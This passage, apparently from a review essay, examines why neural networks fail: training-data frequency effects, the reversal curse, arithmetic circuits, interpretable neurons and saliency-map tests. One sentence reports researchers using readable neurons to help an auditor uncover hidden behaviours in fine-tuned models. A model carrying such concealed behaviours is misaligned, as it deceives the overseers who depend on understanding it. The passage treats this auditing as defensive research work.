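The models generally did better on the common version. Some differences were not statistically significant, often because a weaker model scored close to zero on both. The cipher pair is not perfectly matched, because a model that shifts in the wrong direction still gets the right answer on rot-13. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving 13 places forward or backward gives the same result. This advantage can't explain the whole pattern. GPT-4 scored at least 50 per cent on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common in a large sample of web text, and below 3 per cent on every other shift. A shift of 3 has no such advantage over a shift of 4, but Julius Caesar used it, and many people have copied him.

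As predicted, input probability had little or no effect on most tasks but a large one on dates of birth. This supports the theory more strongly than the gaps alone, because McCoy and colleagues had predicted where the effect would be weak as well as where it would be strong. The theory also implies that when a model has almost no basis for choosing an answer, it will produce a common one. On uncommon shifts, GPT-4 often produced a well-known saying or quotation, and it once answered with Hamlet's "To be or not to be" when the message was about a university professor.

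McCoy and colleagues had to estimate frequencies from public collections of web text, because most of these models' developers don't publish their training data. They also used simple prompts. When they asked GPT-4 to work through the ciphers step by step, its accuracy rose substantially but the same trends remained.

### Reasoning models

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Output probability still affected its accuracy. On the cipher task, o1 decoded 47 per cent of the least likely messages and 92 per cent of the most likely ones.

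In o1, the gaps between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. For example, it scored 100 per cent on first-letter acronyms and 99.9 per cent on the rarer second-letter ones. Near-perfect scores can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in the list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It was also better at a cipher with a shift of 13 than one with a shift of 12, except when the message was very likely text. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare cipher and the rare acronyms than on the common versions, even where its accuracy was almost the same.

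Later studies of other models found similar patterns. According to *CipherBank* (2025), models decoded familiar text such as Shakespeare quotations better than less structured text. In a small example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. The answer is "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o got the second word right, although it is nonsense, but gave the first as "ranker", an English word. Its written reasoning up to that point was correct.

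*Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way of generating task instructions that improved cipher decoding most on the less common shifts. We would expect this if the models lacked practice with these shifts, although the shifts also left more room for improvement. These studies used models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so we don't know how much of the effect remains in the newer models.

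### Rare programming languages

A more recent paper, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), tests models on 80 programming problems in Python and in five "esoteric" languages, which are deliberately strange and have almost no practical use. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands. The code-sharing site GitHub lists about 685,000 projects in Python, 2,028 in Brainfuck and 11 in Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays. The best models solved every problem in Python, but the best score in any of the five esoteric languages was 11.2 per cent.

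The low scores can't all be due to rarity, because these languages are also hard for people to use. The rarer languages in the group also don't consistently score lower. The best result was in Befunge-98, which has only 86 projects on GitHub. Brainfuck has over 20 times as many, but no model solved more than 6.2 per cent of the problems in it. Whitespace has 125 projects, and no model solved any problems in it.

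A few months later, a follow-up study let models edit files and run code. GPT-5.4, whose best earlier score in a single language was 11.2 per cent, now solved 99.7 per cent of the problems across four languages, according to Vaughan (2026), in *The Metaprogramming Reflex*. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9 per cent and Kimi K2.5 only 11.3 per cent. According to the project page, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, the strongest models often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code instead of writing it themselves, and their scores dropped sharply when the researchers forbade this.

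Rarity in the training data therefore still mattered, but a capable model could get around it by working in a language that was common in that data. A forecast based on rarity would have been right about GPT-5.4 without these tools but badly wrong once it had them, so such forecasts need to specify the tools as well as the model.

### Rare facts

Frequency also affects which facts a model can recall. Several early studies found that language models do better on questions whose terms are common in their pretraining data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, using OLMo models, predecessors of Olmo 3. They counted how often pairs such as "Miles Davis" and "trumpet" appeared close together in about 2 trillion tokens.

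For some kinds of fact, a single linear formula links a language model's internal numbers for two related things. For example, one formula might turn the model's numbers for any musician into its numbers for that musician's instrument. In the version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters, such a formula reliably existed for kinds of fact whose pairs had appeared together in the training data about 2,000 times on average. The version with 1 billion parameters needed about 4,400. Where the formula existed, the model also tended to recall the facts more accurately. These are correlations, so they don't prove that adding more mentions of a fact would fix a particular error.

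Current models are trained on far more text, but rare facts still cause errors, for a different reason. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears. They counted it as *known* if the model could also answer separate questions about it, in different wordings and in both directions.

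They compared facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. When tested without reasoning first, Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5 per cent of the rare facts and 99.5 per cent of the popular ones. But it recalled only 63.3 per cent of the rare facts it had encoded, against 84.6 per cent of the popular ones, so most of the facts it failed to recall were encoded in the model. Reasoning before answering narrowed the recall gap between rare and popular facts from about 21 points to 12.5. Page visits only approximate frequency in the training text, and facts on Wikipedia are seldom truly obscure, so the gap may be larger for facts that few people have written about.

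### The reversal curse

The order of words in the training text also affects which questions a model gets wrong. A model that reads "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club" is trained to predict the club from the band, but not the band from the club, so we might expect it to do worse on "Which band played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often could not answer when asked what B is. They named this failure the *reversal curse*.

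Calderon and colleagues found that the reversal curse had weakened by 2026 but not disappeared. For facts it had encoded, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 per cent of questions that followed the order of the text and 74 per cent of reversed ones. With reasoning, the gap fell from 9 points to 2. When the models chose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder than the others. So the models had learned the association in both directions but had trouble producing the answer in one of them. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of the curse, that a model which reads a fact in one order learns nothing about the other.

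### Shortcuts in image classifiers

For image classifiers, the relevant statistic is how often each feature occurs with each label. Objects in ImageNet can often be identified by surface texture, so a network trained on it can classify many of them without learning their shapes. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. People nearly always answered "cat", while standard networks mostly gave the label that matched the texture. A network retrained on pictures with altered textures relied more on shape, so the bias depended on the training data and was not built into that type of network.

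Texture was a shortcut, like the bright object above the kidneys that Elton suspected the vertebra networks relied on. The texture study is better evidence because following the shortcut in its pictures gave the wrong answer. Its result applies to the networks of its time, but by 2023 Google researchers had built a much larger vision network that classified most such pictures by shape.

### Easy questions that current models get wrong

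Models of late 2026 still make errors on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions in 136 families of four. The questions in a family need the same skill and differ only in details such as names or layout. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then counted a family as passed only if all 16 of a model's answers were correct, four for each question. By this measure, the five best models passed an average of 86 per cent of families.

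Their errors were clustered. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8 per cent of individual answers right. If each answer had carried the same independent risk of error, it would have passed about 70 per cent of the families (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It passed 92.4 per cent because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong.

About 73 per cent of the 18 models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often misjudging a position or direction or miscounting objects. Reasoning longer helped much less with these questions than with mathematics. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which used a separate set of 2,876 questions, also found consistent weaknesses in visual tasks that are easy for people. The 73 per cent figure is rough because a language model sorted the errors, although a second model gave almost the same share. It also doesn't reflect everyday use, because Kelly and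 colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

Kelly and colleagues didn't measure how common anything was in the training data, so we don't know whether training frequencies explain these errors. The best candidates for that explanation are the 8 per cent of wrong answers in which a model answered the familiar version of a question. For example, a model gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after someone had changed a key detail. This looks like the same tendency that turned "chanted" into "changed".

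The visual errors are harder to interpret. McCoy and colleagues found that models counting words in a list were often most accurate at multiples of ten, which are common numbers in text. If number frequency also affected how models count objects, their wrong counts should lean towards common numbers. More than half of the object-counting errors were near misses, but a model can also be off by one because it overlooked a partly hidden object. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need pairs of pictures that are equally hard to see but differ in how common their contents or answers are, like the pairs of ciphers.

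### From groups of inputs to single inputs

Frequency predicts the direction of error across many items, but even a large gap between groups may only slightly improve predictions about single items. GPT-4 decodes 51 per cent of likely sentences and 13 per cent of unlikely ones, a gap of 38 points. In a set with equal numbers of each, someone who always guesses that it will fail is right 68 per cent of the time. Someone who knows which sentences are likely, and guesses success for those and failure for the rest, is right 69 per cent of the time.

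Knowing that a fact is rare does not improve predictions of success or failure. Gemini-3-Pro is more likely than not to recall an encoded fact, whether rare or popular, so the best guess is always "success". Rarity is still useful for deciding which answers to check. Someone who checks 100 rare facts should find about 37 failures, compared with about 15 among 100 popular ones.

Individual predictions are reliable when the effect is extreme. For example, a prediction that GPT-4 would fail to decode a message with an uncommon shift would have been right more than 97 per cent of the time. But such cases become rarer as models improve, and o1's results on the easier tasks show that they can disappear quickly.

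Frequency leaves a lot unexplained even in next-word prediction. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tried to predict the probabilities that models with up to 12 billion parameters gave to words in ordinary sentences. Their predictors were how common each word is, how often it follows the words before it, and how similar its meaning is to the meanings of those words. Early in training, these measures explained up to 98 per cent of the variation. Later they still explained at least half, but the fit fell most for the largest models, so the approach may become less informative as models grow. The models also gave common words more probability than the preceding words justified, an error in the same direction as the one McCoy and colleagues found.

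Outsiders often don't know how frequently terms appear in a model's training data. Merullo and colleagues partly got around this by roughly estimating those frequencies from the model's internal numbers. Their method requires access to these numbers, which most leading developers keep private. Counts of pretraining text would also miss accidental correlations in post-training data.

The question families in *Humanity's First Exam* show that task probability does little to predict which individual questions a model will get wrong. The four questions in a family test the same skill, so their task probability is nearly the same. Yet in most of the families where one of the 12 best models made an error, it failed on only one question and got the other three right every time. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed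 on the same version, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three versions together produced only 11. Neither the topic of that version nor its apparent difficulty explains why it misleads most current models.

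## Whether trained networks contain rules or collections of heuristics

Training statistics leave many individual errors unexplained, so some researchers look for the cause inside the models. They record the activity of neurons, change it, and see how the output changes. In small networks trained on a single task, they have sometimes found a rule that can be written in a few lines, but in language models doing ordinary arithmetic they have found thousands of small heuristics. Several papers from late 2026 report that the individual components are much easier to interpret than most researchers had thought, but a list of interpretable components is still far from enough to predict where a model will fail.

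### A network that learned a rule

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add this way with 113 in place of 12, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7.

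The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the held-out pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained network got its answers. Its internal numbers rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs went from 0 to 112, and waves of five frequencies did nearly all the work. Each frequency k amounts to a circle on which the number a sits at the angle wa, where w is 360° × k/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past 112 simply means completing a turn. The network holds each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

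cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

One example is 100 + 20 at the frequency k = 14, where w is about 44.6°. After full turns are removed, the angle for 100 is 140.2° and the angle for 20 is 172.0°. The first identity gives (−0.768)(−0.990) − (0.640)(0.139), or about 0.67. The second gives (0.640)(−0.990) + (−0.768)(0.139), or about −0.74. These are the cosine and sine of 312.2°, the angle for 7.

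The network scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 for the right answer. A single frequency can't separate all the candidates, because 15 is very close to 7 on this circle. Adding the scores from all five frequencies separates them. The table weights the frequencies equally, though their weights in the real network differ somewhat.

| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
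|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing frequencies from the network's output. Removing any one of the five made the error much larger. Removing all the others cut the error by 70 per cent, so they had been making the output slightly worse.

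The trigonometric method is a rule in the full sense, at least for the 113 symbols in the network's vocabulary, and it counts against the claim that networks succeed without ever extracting one. But without a penalty on large weights or some other regularisation, the network kept relying on memorised answers and never generalised. Accuracy was also a poor guide to whether the rule was forming. Between roughly 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the method was developing while the error on new pairs stayed high. Nanda and colleagues could track this by measuring the network's internal waves, but they could not predict when accuracy on new pairs would jump.

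*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in an image generator that did modular arithmetic with pictures. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024), researchers trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers, then worked out and verified its algorithm. Verifying the algorithm makes it possible to vouch for the network's answers to sums that nobody has tested.

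### A rule that looked like noise

Multiplication modulo 113, where only the remainder after dividing by 113 counts, seemed to be different. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on it used every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that those researchers had listed the numbers in the wrong order. Every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder of some power of 3, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 17. When Nguyen sorted the numbers by exponent, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the network's 512 neurons responded almost entirely to one frequency each, compared with none in the ordinary order. About 80 per cent of repeated training runs produced the same mechanism.

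When researchers fail to find a rule, the network may still have one that their tools can't reveal. It may also have a different rule from the one they expect. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks trained with different settings learn different circuits for the same addition task, although it proposes one abstract algorithm that covers them all.

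### Arithmetic in language models

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked inside four general-purpose language models, including two sizes of Llama 3, none of which had been fine-tuned for arithmetic. They gave the models short problems such as 226 − 68, in which each number is a single token.

Their main tool was *activation patching*. They ran a model on "21 + 17 =" and saved its internal activity. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activity with the saved version. If the model became less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38, that component mattered. They tested the components one by one and found a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of the smaller Llama model's performance on problems it could solve. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers of the circuit were enough, or about 3,200 for each of the four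 operations.

They then plotted how active each neuron was for every pair of numbers. Most plots showed a simple pattern. For example, one neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the answers in that range. Other patterns depended on only one of the numbers, such as whether the first was even. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the neurons to patterns of this kind. Each of these neurons whose pattern fits the problem adds a little to the score of 158. None of them works out 158 by itself, but together they usually raise its score above that of every other answer.

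The evidence that these neurons cause the answers is good. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 per cent, on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. They also switched off the neurons whose patterns matched a particular problem. This made the model get many more problems wrong than switching off the same number of neurons whose patterns didn't match.

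The paper is less successful at explaining the model's errors. It compares 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The ones it got wrong matched more heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of applicable heuristics does not explain the errors. But the matching neurons added slightly less, in total, to the score of the right answer. Someone who knew which patterns every neuron responded to, but not exactly how strongly each affected the answer, could not have usefully predicted the errors.

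Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a simpler account. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, a line that winds round as it climbs, and they propose that the models add by the same clock method as Nanda's small network. This account and the heuristics account may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that is active for every tenth result would look like a heuristic on its own and like part of a wave alongside its neighbours. Nikankin and colleagues accept that waves play a role but argue that they are one ingredient among many. They also admit that they looked for patterns people can recognise, and after what happened with multiplication, a shorter description should not be ruled out. But the models make mistakes that a perfect clock would not, so a complete account also has to explain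 where they depart from the clock method.

### How one model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produced individual answers. They trained a substitute network whose units, called *features*, are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. For each answer, they used this network to graph which features influenced which others, and they checked parts of these graphs by suppressing features in the original model.

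For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One combined "about 36" and "about 60" into a total of about 92. The other found the exact last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When someone asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the graph showed no such steps.

The last-digit path is a small table that holds for all whole numbers. The other path is a heuristic, and the combination works only if the estimate is close enough to the true sum. If the estimate were 89 rather than 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85 instead of 95, so we would expect some errors of exactly ten. Llama 3 8B makes similar errors when it adds several numbers. Its wrong answers tend to share most of their digits with the right one without being close to it in value. This is only suggestive,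 since it is a different model. Knowing the mechanism lets us predict the kind of error to expect, but not which sums will go wrong, because that depends on how the estimate varies from sum to sum.

A network can also represent last digits as positions on a circle with ten places, so this account doesn't conflict with the clock. *A geometric calculator*, by Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting networks, describes an addition module that uses several circles at once. For 6 + 8, the module separately finds the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4, and the circles together identify the sum.

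A graph like the one for 36 + 59 explains a single answer. Lindsey and colleagues reported that they got satisfying insight from such graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Image classifiers built from patches

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network that could use only local heuristics and measured how well it classified images. Their BagNet cuts a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into small overlapping patches, scores each patch for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and averages the scores. Because it ignores where the patches are, it can't use the shape of a whole object.

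With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, BagNet's top five guesses included the right class for 87.6 per cent of images. With patches of 17 by 17, the figure was 80.5 per cent, about the same as for AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012. The highest-scoring patches showed that BagNet recognised the tench, a large fish, mainly by fingers against a greenish background, since anglers hold up their catch for the camera. A picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle.

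The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary networks also do without whole shapes. VGG-16, a standard network of the time, scored 90.1 per cent on normal pictures and 79.4 per cent on versions that scrambled the overall shapes but kept the textures. It also made some of the same mistakes as BagNet. Both misclassified a picture of a cleaver with some cucumber, and BagNet's patches showed why "Granny Smith" was a plausible answer, because the edges of the cucumber look like apple. But already in 2019, deeper and more accurate networks resembled BagNet less, because they depended more on how distant parts of the image fit together.

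BagNet is the most predictable collection of heuristics described so far, because it simply averages the evidence from small image patches. The patches it uses to identify a tench often show the fingers of the angler holding the fish, so anyone who has seen them can predict that BagNet may miss a tench in a river or mistake another fish for a tench when an angler is holding it.

### Good predictions without a coherent map

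Researchers can also test for a rule without examining the network's internals. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always proposed legal turns. To test whether this meant they had learned the street map, Vafa and colleagues used two requirements that any real map satisfies. Two routes that end at the same junction must allow exactly the same continuations, and if two routes end at different junctions, some continuation must be possible after one but not the other.

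Models trained on efficient routes often violated both requirements. When the researchers reconstructed the street maps implied by the models' directions, they found streets that don't exist and connections that would need flyovers. In one test, forcing the models to take detours at about 1 per cent of turns reduced the share of valid routes from nearly all to roughly two thirds. Models trained on random walks had more coherent maps and handled detours better, presumably because their training data included many more ways of getting from one place to another.

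The coherence test is more useful for forecasting than another accuracy score. The models scored almost perfectly on the ordinary test, but the coherence test pointed to a particular weakness before anyone tried a detour. However, the tester must already know the true structure of the domain, and nobody has the equivalent of a street map for medical advice or for most of what people ask a chatbot.

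Research on the board game Othello shows that a model can have an accurate picture of its domain and still rely on heuristics. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves and could read the state of the board from its internal numbers. Later researchers, whose work Nikankin and colleagues cite, found that the model predicts legal moves using many separate heuristics. Heuristics may be good enough in Othello because the board is small, but Nikankin and colleagues point out that no heuristic is likely to cover every possible result in arithmetic.

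### Why readable parts don't give a short explanation

Nanda's network and Llama 3 both contain neurons that a person can describe. In Nanda's network, 433 of the 512 neurons each follow a single frequency. These neurons all have the same form and differ only in a few numbers, so two identities and five frequencies cover them. Llama's subtraction neurons have no such common form, so each of the 3,200 needs its own description. At 15 words each, the descriptions would total 48,000 words and cover only subtraction with numbers up to 1,000.

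A description that lists every heuristic would also be inaccurate, because Nikankin and colleagues found that many heuristics don't apply everywhere they should. A neuron might respond to most problems that start with an even number but not to 226 − 68. If the exceptions follow a pattern, the description can include it, but if they don't, the only full description is a list of the neuron's activity on every problem, which is no shorter than the data it is meant to explain.

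This problem is worse for errors, because they occur where the totals are close. Suppose the right answer scores 10.0, a wrong one scores 9.8, and we can estimate each total from the descriptions to within 5 per cent. The estimates would show that both answers are strong candidates, but not which one scores higher. The same estimates would work well where the right answer leads by a wide margin, but the model is rarely wrong on those problems. A set of descriptions can therefore explain most of a model's behaviour but very few of its failures.

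If a system really is a large collection of unrelated heuristics, no short mechanistic explanation can account for all its answers, even if each heuristic is easy to read. A short explanation has to leave out most of the heuristics, and some of those will decide some of the answers. For example, "the model subtracts" is nearly always right, but it doesn't show where the exceptions are. The full list of heuristics might contain the exceptions, but no one could find them by reading it.

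### Neurons that are easier to read

Until recently, even the individual parts of a network seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons are *polysemantic*, responding to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image network that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that networks with more concepts than neurons represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Many researchers therefore train a second network to separate the concepts, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

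In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls them its two poles. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles appear to have one main job, another 7 per cent appear to have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Many odd mixtures make sense once one knows how the neuron developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how much weak activity one counts and what one regards as a single job.

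A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested this more formally on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92 per cent of the studied neuron activity at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote a plain-language description of each neuron. From the description alone, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activity from its description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching it off.

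Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for Saint John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these have an understandable connection to the fact.

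These results make a strong case that the earlier view was too pessimistic. They come from different groups and models, and the John neuron seemed muddled only until researchers asked a better question. The numbers should be read with caution, however, because telling text that strongly activates a neuron from random text is an easy test. For a Colorado neuron, text about Colorado should be easy to tell from random text, but harder to tell from a passage about Utah. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes the related objection that descriptions should be tested on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns new to the model, since those are the cases where people need predictions.

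*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many ways of interpreting networks can produce convincing explanations even of networks with random, untrained weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions using the standard statistics of the time. The switching-off and simulation tests give the 2026 findings better support than convincing explanations alone would. But the warning includes some causal methods, so the descriptions still need to outperform explicit alternatives.

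### Readable neurons and predictable outputs

The number of neurons matters as well as their clarity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, always allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest version to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of the same type, though in one of them by only 40 per cent. If Shone and Dunlap's 1 per cent applied to the largest Gemma model, as many as 2,860 of those neurons could be adding two unrelated concepts at any one token. The other 283,000 would be perfectly readable, but there would still be far too many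 for anyone to go through.

Neurons also affect one another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suspects that the compression researchers used to attribute to neurons occurs instead in the shared stream of numbers that carries information between layers. If so, the information passing between neurons may be hard to interpret even when each neuron is clear. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) gives a precedent from biology. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but the map was not enough to explain how the worm behaves.

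Readable neurons are already useful to an investigator who knows roughly what to look for. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that such neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Predicting errors is harder. Tests so far mostly measure whether a description predicts when a neuron will be active. A description of 3,200 subtraction neurons could do well on all these tests without letting anyone predict whether the model will answer 158 or 148.

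## Whether explanations help people foresee a network's errors

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people predict a network's behaviour by giving them the explanation and asking what the network will do with a new input. In most of these tests, explanations have helped little or not at all. The main exceptions are tests in which the inputs are records with a few named features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure.

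### Prediction as a test

A model is *simulatable* if a person can predict its output for new inputs. In a forward test, the person studies some examples and then predicts the model's answers to others. In a counterfactual test, the person sees one input with the model's answer and predicts the answer to an edited version. Both tests measure how much better people predict with the explanation than without it.

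An explanation can help people predict a model's behaviour even when that behaviour is bad. *Self-CTRL* (2026), a paper on training models to explain themselves, gives the example of a hypothetical model that refuses prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". Anyone who knows this rule can predict that the model will refuse a question about bomb disposal and answer one about making poison.

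In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran the first tests designed to isolate the effect of explanations. They recruited 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of small networks. Some networks classified film reviews as positive or negative, and others estimated from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Half of the networks' answers were wrong, so participants couldn't do well just by working out the right answer.

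The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the network's outputs for similar inputs, then lists the features with the largest weights. Anchor gives a condition under which the network's answer almost always stays the same. Prototype shows the most similar known example, and Decision Boundary shows a few edits that would change the answer. The fifth kind combined these four methods.

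LIME raised people's accuracy in predicting the model's output on the census data by about 11 points, from an average of 71 per cent. The Prototype method raised accuracy by nearly 10 points in counterfactual tests, but not in forward tests. No other gain was statistically significant. Both gains are uncertain. The plausible range for LIME is 2 to 20 points, and Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, so we would expect about one significant result by chance.

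One example shows how an explanation can be true but not help people predict a network's behaviour. A network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Anchor's explanation was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". Participants then had to predict the rating of an edited version that began "A teary film". The explanation covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help them predict the new rating. The network rated the edited version as negative, and participants predicted this in only 7 of 13 responses after seeing the various explanations.

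Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an answer. Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher ratings went with better predictions, so asking people whether they find an explanation helpful can't replace testing their predictions.

### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. The simplest kind, a gradient map, shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change the network's score. Many saliency maps look convincing because they pick out the object in the picture.

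Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroyed what it had learned. The maps from two popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same. An edge detector, which involves no network, produced similar pictures. Plain gradient maps and a method called GradCAM did change, both in this test and when the network was trained on shuffled labels. Elton's summary that saliency maps look nearly the same after such changes is therefore too broad. However, a map that passes the test depends on the network but may still highlight the wrong pixels.

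Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the pixels that a method ranks as most important matter for accuracy. They blanked out those pixels in every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured how far its accuracy fell. When they blanked out a random 90 per cent of pixels, the accuracy of an ImageNet network fell from 77 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but a network trained on such images reached 64 per cent. The retraining is essential because most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

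For three common methods (gradient maps, Guided Backprop and integrated gradients), removing the "important" pixels did no more damage than removing random ones. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from several noisy copies of the same picture, did far better.

Later papers found problems with both tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of randomising the weights depend on the task and images, and that Guided Backprop passes a modified version. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reported that the retraining test has a bias related to how blurry a map is. This fits an earlier finding in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) that smoothing one method's maps improved its score. In that paper, GradCAM and three other methods identified important pixels, so the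 failures don't extend to saliency maps in general. But a map that highlights the right pixels doesn't show what the network would output if those pixels changed.

### Tools that read a model's internal activity

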